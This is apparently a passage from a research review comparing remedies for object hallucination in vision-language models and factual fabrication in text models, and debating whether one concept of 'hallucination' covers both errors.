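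### Do the gains on images hold up?

Ren and colleagues developed a version for images, NoLan, in which the second run has no photograph. Its stronger variant, NoLan-Plus, subtracts more when the photograph changes the model's prediction less. The researchers report gains on POPE for several models, but compared NoLan with sampling, which draws each answer at random according to the model's probabilities.

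Sampling is a weak baseline for yes/no questions. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which LLaVA-1.5 is asked about a mobile phone that isn't in the picture. The model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Sampling is therefore wrong 8.8% of the time, while greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely word, is never wrong. Contrastive decoding with $\alpha=1$ doubles the scores from the normal run. If the run without the photograph favours neither answer, the probability of "yes" drops to 0.9%. Accuracy improves simply because the system samples unlikely answers less often.

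The table compares accuracy on POPE's COCO photographs for the same model, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

| Method | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling (Ren and colleagues) | 83.3% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| NoLan-Plus (Ren and colleagues) | 87.0% | 85.6% | 83.6% |
| Greedy decoding (Yin and colleagues) | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.6% |

Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely word, does as well as NoLan-Plus, which subtracts the language prior. Their shares of "yes" answers are also almost the same on every split (for NoLan-Plus, calculated from the published figures). The two studies may have used different prompts, but these results give no evidence that subtracting the language prior improves on greedy decoding.

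Yin and colleagues made a fairer comparison using visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which adds noise to the photograph for the second run. Compared with greedy decoding, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the random split from 87.1% to 88.6%, but also raised its share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4%. Those figures imply that the model recognised more of the objects that were present (85%, up from 76%) but also hallucinated more, accepting 8% of absent objects, up from 2%.

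Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) runs the model again on a noisy copy of the picture and subtracts that run's scores from the original ones. The model usually answers "no" when the picture is noisy, so the subtraction pushes it towards "yes". This improves accuracy when the model says "no" too often and lowers it otherwise. On a set where LLaVA-1.5 already answered "yes" 54% of the time, VCD reduced accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%. In some cases, adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt worked as well as VCD. On the random split, the added prompt raised the larger LLaVA-1.5 model's accuracy from 86.7% to 90.2%, compared with 89.2% for VCD.

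VCD increased hallucination in captions, where there is no balance of yes and no answers to correct. The share of captions with an invented object rose from 21.6% under greedy decoding to 25.4% with VCD.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, found the same with newer models. When Qwen2.5-VL wrote detailed captions, 31.2% contained an invented object under sampling, 28.8% under VCD and 22.8% under greedy decoding. Sampling with the plausibility rule but no subtraction gave 23.5%. In LLaVA-1.5, 57.2% of captions contained an invented object under VCD, compared with 51.4% when random noise replaced the subtracted term.

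The researchers used probes to explain this failure. With a noisy picture, LLaVA-1.5's activations still carried much of the information about whether an object was there, so the subtraction cancelled part of the signal it was supposed to strengthen. VCD pushed the model further towards "yes" on 96.5% of the questions it had wrongly answered "yes".

That explanation doesn't apply to NoLan, because a run without a photograph contains no information about what the photograph shows. But NoLan can also increase hallucination. On the random split, it raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL from 83.7% to 88.6%. The published precision and recall imply that the model recognised many more of the objects that were present, but also that the share of absent objects it accepted rose from 0.5% to 6.4%.

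Context-aware decoding is less open to these objections. In the test with replaced names, Shi and colleagues used greedy decoding both with and without the subtraction, so the gains can't come from less random sampling. However, modality may not explain the difference between the two results. The document in that test contradicted the model's memory by design, so weakening memory almost always helped, whereas in an ordinary photograph the expected object is often there. Pictures of blue strawberries or five-legged dogs would match the altered documents more closely.

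*Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Owl, a more recent method that neither critique tested. Owl strengthens attention to the image in one run and to the text in another, then contrasts the two. The researchers report a 22.9% improvement on CHAIR. They also found that strengthening only the attention to the image reduced hallucination but shortened the captions, and shorter captions can lower CHAIR$_s$ even if the model uses the image no better. They designed Owl partly to avoid this, but its scores still need to be read together with the length of its captions.

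### When there is no evidence to remove

A question such as "What is the capital of Washington State?" comes with no document or photograph, so a second run could leave out only the question itself. *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (2024) likewise notes that context-aware decoding assumes a supplied context, whereas a method called DoLa does not.

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, contrast two layers of a single run. They apply the logit lens to an early layer and compare the resulting probabilities $q$ with those from the last layer:

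$$s(y)=\log q_{\text{last}}(y)-\log q_{\text{early}}(y)$$

In their example, "Seattle" is likely at every layer because it is a plausible answer, while the correct answer, "Olympia", becomes more likely in the later layers. Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 30% in both the early and last layers, and "Olympia" rises from 3% to 24%. Normal decoding picks "Seattle", but DoLa gives "Seattle" a score of 0 and "Olympia" a score of $\log 8$, or about 2.1, so it picks "Olympia". For each token, DoLa uses the early layer whose prediction differs most from the last layer's, and it applies the same plausibility rule as other contrastive methods.

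DoLa relies on the model adding facts in its later layers. This fits the findings that late attention heads extract stored attributes and that many wrong answers result from weak support for the right token at the output. But DoLa can't produce a fact the model never stored. If "Olympia" gained no support in the later layers, the contrast would favour whichever word did.

On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by 12–17 percentage points in four LLaMA models from 2023. Part of this gain came from fewer refusals, which TruthfulQA counts as truthful but uninformative. In the 33-billion-parameter model, refusals fell from 38.1% to 8.2% and truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, so the model made more false statements with DoLa than without it. In the other three models, the share of truthful answers rose by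 4 to 12 points.

FACTOR gives a cleaner result because models choose between true and false continuations of a text and can't refuse. DoLa's gains there were 0.2 to 3.7 points. Contrastive methods can therefore raise the main score for both kinds of model by making a vision-language model more likely to answer "yes" and a text model more likely to answer at all.

### Training on corrected answers

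Another family of remedies trains the model on pairs of responses, one better than the other. In a common form, direct preference optimisation, the loss for one pair is

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y^+)}{p_0(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{p(y^-)}{p_0(y^-)}\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the better response, $y^-$ the worse one, $p$ the probability under the model in training and $p_0$ the probability before training began. $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the training pulls the model away from its starting point. The loss falls when the model makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one.

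The formula is the same for images and text, but good pairs are easier to make for images. If a caption for the picture of a dog mentions a car that isn't there, an annotator deletes the car, and the corrected caption is right for every model. For a question about Adam Kalai's birthday, the better response depends on the model, which should give the date if it can recall it and say "I don't know" if it can't.

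Preference pairs that always favour the right birthday could teach a model that can't recall that date to guess at other birthdays, while pairs that always favour "I don't know" could make it withhold dates it can recall. Developers therefore have to estimate what each model can recall, for example by asking it the same question several times. The same difficulty arises with images when one VLM can make out a shape and another can't, but not with a clearly visible dog.

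Both kinds of training change how readily a model asserts something. Li and colleagues' training made LLaVA-1.5 answer "no" more often, and GPT-5-thinking-mini avoided wrong answers mostly by abstaining. Li and colleagues' method also reduced invented objects in captions, which is better evidence that training can do more than shift a yes/no threshold.

The decisive experiment would train a VLM only on corrected captions and then test whether it makes up people's birthdays, or train it to abstain when it doesn't know a birthday and then count the objects it invents when describing images. The closest evidence comes from successive OpenAI models, in which the rate of factual errors and the rate of answering questions about missing images did not always change together. But those models differ in many ways besides their training against these errors.

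### Fetching more evidence

A text model that doesn't know a fact can search the web. In the HalluHard test, search roughly halved Claude Opus 4.5's rate of hallucinated claims, but GPT-5.2 still made many claims that its cited sources didn't support.

Search changes the kind of error that remains. When a model answers without search, a wrong birthday comes from its memory. Search may put a page with the right date in the prompt, and a model that misreports that page makes a faithfulness error, as a captioner does when it adds a car that isn't in the image. The system could then also use context-aware decoding, which needs a document because it compares the model's predictions with and without one.

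A retrieved page can also do harm. Tao and Agrawal gave Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) different kinds of passage, with 100 questions for each. The passages in the second row contained a wrong answer of the right type, such as a nearby year.

| Passage | Correct without it | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Restates the right answer | 48% | 83% |
| Contains a plausible wrong answer | 50% | 29% |
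| Helps with a question the model tends to get wrong | 8% | 64% |

GPT-5.2 also lost accuracy when questions it could already answer came with a misleading passage. The researchers designed these passages to mislead, so text from an ordinary search would probably reduce accuracy less.

A VLM already has its evidence, so the counterpart of a search is a closer look. Sanogo and Ardiccioni (2025), in *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence*, built a system that decides when such a look is needed. It combines four signs of uncertainty:

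- the model spreads its probability over many possible words;
- its attention is scattered across the image;
- repeated answers differ in meaning;
- the answer contains hedges such as "possibly".

If the combined score is high, the system finds regions that received little attention, enlarges them up to twofold and checks each with a specific question, such as whether a car is visible there. It then revises the answer and can repeat the process. In one example, the count of cars in a car park rose from 12 to 21.

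The researchers tested only Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They report that its accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions rose by 4.7 points and its hallucination rate fell by 9.8 points. The method is better suited to missed objects than to invented ones because it searches neglected regions first. Wang and colleagues found that invented objects often arise from an ambiguous region that already has the model's attention, such as the folds of clothing that were misidentified as a handbag.

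Enlarging a region of an image helps when the details are in the file but too small for the encoder to pick up. It doesn't help if the photograph is blurred, and it can't supply a fact such as Robin Williams's birthplace. Web search can supply the birthplace, but it can't settle whether a car stood behind the dog in a particular photograph. A separate object detector is more like web search than enlarging is, because it brings in evidence from outside the VLM. Woodpecker, a system of this kind, has five stages, and Ren and colleagues say many of them rely heavily on other models.

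More evidence of either kind also doesn't help if the model doesn't use it, as happened with the five-legged animals. Cropping tools likewise barely helped models notice that an essential part of a picture was missing.

### Thinking for longer

Reasoning before answering reduces some factual fabrication. In 2026 tests by Calderon and colleagues, it helped models recall many stored facts that they had otherwise failed to recall. It produced few facts that the models had not stored, so it can't replace a search.

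The results for images are more mixed. Writing down the person's name first can help a VLM recall facts about someone in a picture. Reasoning helps less when the model has to examine the image closely, and it raised scores only slightly on the altered images in CounterCount, also from 2026.

The image may lose influence as a model writes more. Ren and colleagues measured this in LLaVA-1.5 by comparing its predictions with and without the image, given the same preceding text. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions averaged 1.36 for the first token, 0.57 for the fifth and 0.42 for the thirteenth. They take the decline to mean that hallucination becomes more likely later in a response.

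Some of this decline would occur even in a perfect model. Once the caption reads "A dog is running across the", the text alone shows that there is a dog, so predictions made without the photograph should become more similar to those made with it. The measurement also covers only 13 tokens from a model that doesn't reason at length, so it doesn't establish that long reasoning makes a model neglect the image.

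Longer reasoning gives a VLM more opportunities to describe something that isn't there, even if its final answer is right, as with Idefics2 and the motorcycle. To find out whether reasoning reduces hallucination in VLMs, researchers therefore need to count false objects in the full text as well as mark the final answers.

### The remedies side by side

Researchers have also intervened directly on a model's components. Suppressing "hallucination pathways" makes VLMs miss more real objects, and amplifying abstention similarly makes text models refuse more questions they should answer. Strengthening attention heads associated with truthfulness is one of the few remedies that a single study has tested on both errors. Because one remedy may not suit every failure, another approach is to sort failures by cause and choose a remedy for each.

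| Remedy | Effect on object hallucination | Effect on factual fabrication | Did one of these studies measure both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding with weakened evidence | No clear gain over greedy decoding, and VCD made captions worse | Doesn't apply without a document; with one, it improves faithfulness when the document contradicts memory | No |
| Contrasting layers (DoLa) | The original study covered only text models | Small gains on FACTOR; larger ones on TruthfulQA, partly from fewer refusals | No |
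| Preference and abstention training | Fewer invented objects, but more real ones missed | Far fewer wrong answers, mostly through abstention | Only related errors, across OpenAI's models |
| Web search | Can't establish what a particular photograph shows | Large reductions, but models still misreport sources and misleading pages do harm | No |
| Cropping and checking again | Gains reported for one model | Can't supply a missing fact | No |
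| Longer reasoning | Little direct evidence; small gains on counting in altered images | Recovers many stored facts but few that are missing | No |
| Suppressing or amplifying pathways | Up to 76% fewer false "yes" answers, but more real objects missed | Fewer answers to unanswerable questions, but more needless refusals | No |
| Strengthening truthful heads | Fewer invented objects in LLaVA-1.5's captions; weak or mixed results in Qwen models | Almost no change on TruthfulQA | Yes, but in different models |
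| Choosing a remedy by type of failure | Not tested on captions; GPT-5 named people and things that the VLM couldn't recognise | GPT-5 supplied missing facts, which usually produced most of the gain | It measured failures of recognition and of recall, but not invented objects |

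## Is one concept of hallucination enough?

Papers on remedies for either error report a reduction in "hallucination", so a 40% reduction could mean fewer invented cars, invented birthdays or bad summaries. The word covers all three mainly because of how researchers came to use it.

### How the word spread

In computer vision around 2000, "hallucination" meant deliberately adding realistic detail to a low-resolution picture, as Chen and colleagues recount in their survey of multimodal hallucination. By the late 2010s, the word also meant an error. Katherine Lee and other machine translation researchers used it for translations unrelated to the source sentence, and Rohrbach and colleagues used it for captions that named absent objects.

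In 2020, Joshua Maynez and other researchers used "hallucination" for anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. Their division of hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic became standard. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* extends it to image captions. An intrinsic hallucination is an object that is definitely not in the picture, and an extrinsic one is an object whose presence we can't determine from the picture.

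In all these uses, a hallucination was an error relative to the model's input. When language models began answering questions without a source document, researchers, and later newspapers, also called a chatbot's false statements hallucinations, so the invented birthday now had the same name as the invented car. The word spread because the errors looked alike, not because anyone had traced them to a common cause.

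### One definition for every setting

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) makes the most developed case for a single concept. (This is not the team that studied the two pathways in VLMs.) The paper begins with an example in which a model is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general-knowledge questions might not, because it is true.

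Liu and colleagues argue that both researchers are relying on assumptions they haven't stated. Their definition has four parts:

- The reference world, $W$, is whatever determines the truth for the task. It can be a document, a database, a simulator or the real world.
- The view, $V$, is the part of that world that the model can observe.
- The conflict policy, $P$, determines which source prevails when two disagree.
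- The truth function, $T$, labels each claim true, false or unknown, given the world and the policy.

If $x$ is the input, $y$ the output and $C(y)$ the set of claims in the output, then

$$y\text{ is a hallucination}\iff T_{W,P}(x,c)=\text{false for at least one }c\in C(y)$$

The reply about Holmes is a hallucination if the passage is the reference world and overrides everything else, but not if the reference world is the real London. Similarly, the question determines whether "red" is a wrong answer about the recoloured strawberry.

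The table applies the definition to the two errors.

| | The absent car | The false date of birth |
|---|---|---|
| Reference world | The scene in the photograph | Real dates of birth |
| View | The whole photograph | Nothing beyond the question |
| Conflict policy | The photograph overrides expectations | The real date overrides the model's memory |
| Claim | "A car stands behind the dog" | "Adam Kalai was born on 3 July" |
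| Truth value | False | False |

The biggest difference is in the view, meaning what the model can consult. Liu and colleagues discuss a case in which a model names Haruki Murakami, instead of Jon Fosse, as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The model has no records to consult, but a reference world still exists, and the claim is false in it.

The definition doesn't cover every earlier use of the word. Maynez would have counted the unsupported remark about Khartoum in a summary of the Nile paragraph as a hallucination, but under this definition only false claims are hallucinations, and the remark's truth value is "unknown". One could add a rule that the document is complete, so that anything it omits is false. The car example needs a similar rule, because a photograph doesn't show what is outside the frame.

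### What the definition leaves open

The main objection to this definition is that its adjustable parts contain everything that distinguishes the car from the birthday. The two errors then have in common only that each makes a claim that is false by the chosen standard, and so does a misprint in a railway timetable. We therefore can't infer from the definition whether the two errors arise in the same part of a model or respond to the same remedy.

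Liu and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that summaries, factual questions and software agents each have their own measures and remedies and don't need a common framework. They reply that the definition forces benchmark designers to state their assumptions by specifying the reference world, what the model can see and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Other researchers could then tell whether two scores measure the same thing.

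The designer would also have to say how to turn text into claims. Liu and colleagues insist that "X is likely true" is a different claim from "X is true", whereas CHAIR counts "possibly a car" as a claim that there is a car. Stating the rule would help because many apparent disagreements between tests of the two errors come from unstated scoring rules.

Liu and colleagues also use the framework to explain why remedies work only in some settings. Retrieval gives the model a larger view, so it helps when the missing facts are in documents, but it barely helps when the truth depends on the state of a running program. By the same reasoning, a web search should help with the birthday and not with the car, and it does. But one could predict this without the framework, because the photograph is already in the input. The framework doesn't predict whether a model will use the evidence it has, which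 is a harder question. Liu and colleagues accept that models can misinterpret even perfectly retrieved facts, and they describe their claim as diagnostic.

The paper is also unclear about whether hallucination concerns a model's output or what happens inside the model. In prose, Liu and colleagues define hallucination as inaccurate internal world modelling, and they exclude cases in which a model may register its own uncertainty but has learned to sound confident. Their formula depends only on the output, so it does not exclude those cases.

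Many VLM errors fall into this gap. LLaVA-1.5 often answered that a covered object was present even though probes of the model's activations could detect that the object was missing. This is a hallucination under the formula but may not be one under the prose definition, since the model's internal information was correct. A benchmark can apply the formula, but applying the prose definition would require examining the model's activations for every answer.

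The same ambiguity weakens their reply to Kalai and colleagues, who blame hallucination on training and grading that reward guessing. Liu and colleagues imagine an agent whose internal model of a web page omits the "Submit" button. A well-calibrated agent would admit that it doesn't know how to proceed, and the task would still fail. But the agent would have made no false claim, so by their own definition it wouldn't have hallucinated. The example shows that abstaining doesn't make a model more capable, which Kalai and colleagues don't dispute.

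### A benchmark with known worlds

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), by most of the same researchers, presents a benchmark built on this definition. It has 1,718 questions about three kinds of world in which a computer can determine the truth: small grids of rooms with hazards such as fire and floods, chess positions, and the logs of software tasks on a Linux machine. The questions fall into five types. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for two models from the first half of 2026, both with thinking switched on.

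| What the question requires | GPT-5.5: grids | GPT-5.5: chess | GPT-5.5: logs | Claude Opus 4.6: grids | Claude Opus 4.6: chess | Claude Opus 4.6: logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading what is in view | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 22.7 | 9.5 |
| Keeping track of earlier states | 5.9 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 10.2 |
| Working out causes and effects | 25.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 25.2 | 48.0 | 10.4 |
| Recognising that the evidence is insufficient | 0.1 | – | 23.1 | 3.4 | – | 39.4 |
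| Combining several of these | 2.7 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 9.4 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that hallucinations arise from "qualitatively distinct failure modes". The uneven scores alone don't establish this, since a single weakness would also cause more errors on harder questions. Comparing models gives better evidence. With thinking enabled, Claude Opus 4.6 got 2.1% of the chess memory questions wrong and 48.0% of the causal ones, while GPT-5.4-mini got 75.0% and 13.0% wrong. If both types of error reflected one underlying ability, one model should have done better on both.

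Thinking also affected the types of error differently. In the grids, it reduced Claude Opus 4.6's rate of errors about what was in view from 3.7% to 1.7% but raised its rate of errors about causes and effects from 20.1% to 25.2%. A single definition of hallucination can therefore cover errors that respond to the same change in opposite ways.

Some questions test the conflict policy. In one grid level, a signpost contradicts what the model has observed, and even strong models partly follow the signpost. In chess, adding a line of code that misdescribed the position raised GPT-5.5's error rate from 0.3% to 4.0%, although the prompt also contained the correct board. VLMs make a similar mistake when a prompt overstates the number of objects in a picture. Both sources in the chess test are text, so a model can rely on a false statement over better evidence even without images.

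HalluWorld has no photographs. Its "perceptual" questions are about a list, a board drawn in characters or a log, so success on them is little evidence that a model won't invent cars when it describes a photograph. The benchmark also uses the term "hallucination" broadly. If a model miscounts the undefended pieces after an imaginary chess move, the error counts as a hallucination, though most people would call it a mistake in reasoning. In the earlier paper, Liu and colleagues warn against calling every wrong answer a hallucination, but their benchmark comes close to doing so.

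### Ways of dividing the errors

Many authors keep the term "hallucination" but divide it into types. Chen and colleagues define it as any inconsistency with either the input or established world knowledge, then separate faithfulness errors from factuality errors. They apply the same scheme to image generators, so a picture of pears counts as a faithfulness error if the user asked for peaches. Their definition combines two standards of truth without implying that the errors have anything else in common.

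Others divide the errors by cause. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) uses "confabulation" only for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When given identical instructions to name the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. The paper separates confabulations from consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from bad training data, and calls it "unhelpful" to combine these mechanisms under one name.

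Both kinds of error can occur with images and with text. DeepSeek-V3 made an arbitrary error when it gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. A VLM that reports four legs every time it is shown a five-legged dog makes a consistent one. An invented object could be either kind, depending on whether it appears in every caption of the picture or only in some.

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, want to replace "hallucination" with "confabulation" for the false output of language models generally. In psychiatry, confabulation is the production of false memories without any intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues argue that the term fits a model that generates plausible details from learned patterns, and that it doesn't imply sensory experience. They admit that it is less familiar.

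They also compare language models to the brain's left hemisphere working without the right, and human oversight to the missing right hemisphere. The comparison doesn't explain why a model gets a particular birthday wrong, though it may be a memorable argument for checking a chatbot's answers. "Confabulation" also already has two meanings, since Smith and colleagues don't require the errors to be arbitrary.

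Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject "confabulation" too, because people who confabulate memories seem to remember events from their own past, and a chatbot has no such past. Pantsar and Fabry also reject "bullshit", which Michael Hicks and two other philosophers had proposed that year. Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Hicks and his colleagues use the word for statements made with indifference to the truth. What they call "soft" bullshit doesn't require an intention to mislead, so a chatbot can produce it without having intentions.

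"Bullshit" describes a way of producing statements, true or false, so the term can't distinguish a correct answer about someone's birthday from a wrong one. It also fits poorly with researchers' finding that signals inside models of how familiar a name is affect whether the model answers or refuses. These signals make the output depend on what the model has learned, although they don't amount to caring about the truth.

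Hicks et al. also warn that "hallucination" suggests the wrong cure, because it implies that better input would correct the model. But better input, such as web search results, often does help with factual fabrication.

Pantsar and Fabry ask what would be lost if people stopped using mental metaphors for chatbot mistakes. Little would probably be lost in the birthday example, since "false statement" is clear enough. But the summary's sentence about Khartoum isn't false, so researchers would still need another term for claims that the input doesn't support.

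### Does a word about perception fit either error?

In people, a hallucination is a perception without an external stimulus. Pantsar and Fabry object to applying the term to chatbots, arguing that only a conscious being can hallucinate and that there is no evidence that chatbots are conscious. They add that hallucination happens in perception, whereas a chatbot makes its mistakes in producing language, which is a form of action. They discuss only text but say that their arguments extend to multimodal models. The argument about consciousness does, but the one about perception is weaker for a VLM, because its caption depends on processing an image and the error can begin in that processing.

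de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, draw the line in a different place. They consider "confabulation" the better word for the errors of text models but find "hallucination" more fitting for speech recognition. Whisper, OpenAI's transcription system, sometimes inserts words that nobody spoke, and does so more often when a recording contains silence or unclear speech. People who hear voices are likewise more prone to perceive words in ambiguous sounds. The likeness is functional, as de Boer and colleagues stress, since Whisper calculates likely words and doesn't hear anything.

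Like Whisper, a captioner turns a signal into text and makes more errors when the signal is unclear. De Boer and colleagues don't apply this reasoning to images, but it implies that "hallucination" suits the invented car better than the invented birthday.

The psychological term fits loosely even for the car, because the model does have a stimulus. When a VLM mistakes folds of clothing for a handbag, the nearest human equivalent is an illusion, in which someone misinterprets something that is really there. HallusionBench draws a similar distinction between "language hallucination", in which expectations override the image, and "visual illusion", in which the model misinterprets it. A chatbot that describes a fracture in an X-ray nobody has supplied comes closest to perceiving without a stimulus. The psychological terms would therefore divide VLM errors into different kinds, as well as separating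 them from false birthdays.

Whether "hallucination" is a good metaphor is a separate question from whether the two errors belong together, because a useful category can have a poor name. "Malaria" means "bad air", and doctors kept the word after they learned that a parasite causes the disease.

### Three kinds of unity

Two errors can be grouped by definition, by cause or by which remedies work on them, and these groupings can differ. For example, doctors diagnose anaemia from a low level of haemoglobin in the blood, whether it results from bleeding or a lack of vitamin B12. A transfusion raises the level in either case, but vitamin B12 treats only the anaemia caused by the deficiency.

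A single definition of hallucination requires a test that different people can apply to both errors and get the same result. Researchers have to fix the reference world, the conflict policy and the rule for extracting claims before they see the answers. They also need to agree on how to treat unsupported claims that may be true, and on which wrong answers are *not* hallucinations. The formula of Liu and colleagues meets most of these requirements, but benchmark designers still have to choose how to treat unsupported claims, and HalluWorld shows how easily the distinction between hallucinations and other wrong answers can be lost.

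Object hallucination and factual fabrication could resemble each other without sharing a cause. They share one only if both depend on a common factor, so that changing it in a single model, with other conditions held constant, changes both errors. The factor could be a set of attention heads, a stored association or a training incentive, and the errors might share one of these but not the others.

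There is early evidence of a common incentive. Rohrbach and colleagues compared captioning models before and after training that directly rewarded a high score on CIDEr, a measure of how closely a caption matches human-written ones. The share of captions with an invented object rose in three of five models, in one case from 8.4% to 13.6%, stayed the same in one and fell slightly in the other. The researchers suggest that CIDEr doesn't penalise invented objects enough. In one example, a caption that wrongly placed a woman on a bench scored 0.87, while a correct caption without the bench scored 0.54.

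This resembles Kalai and colleagues' argument that grading rewards guessing, although the measure is different and the captioners were small models, a type developers have since replaced. The two kinds of error could also share an incentive but arise from separate mechanisms inside the model.

de Boer and colleagues offer a more abstract candidate. They suggest that hallucinations and confabulations, in people and machines, both arise when the balance between expectation and evidence is distorted. The invented chair in a dark room fits this description. The birthday would be the extreme case, with no evidence in the input at all. But a lucky guess comes about in the same way, so the account says more about how models predict than about why they make errors. To become a causal claim, it would have to identify something that sets the balance in both cases and that researchers could change.

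Unity in practice concerns what developers and users should do about the two errors. To treat them as one problem, developers would need a remedy that reduces both in the same model without just making it say less, or a test of one that reliably predicts the other. The errors wouldn't need a common cause. A separate checker with access to the photograph and to reliable records could remove false claims of both kinds, just as a transfusion can treat anaemia from different causes.

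Users need to check for the two errors in different ways, and a general warning that "AI can hallucinate" doesn't help them choose which check to make. Blind people who rely on captions can't check them in the simplest way, by looking at the photograph.
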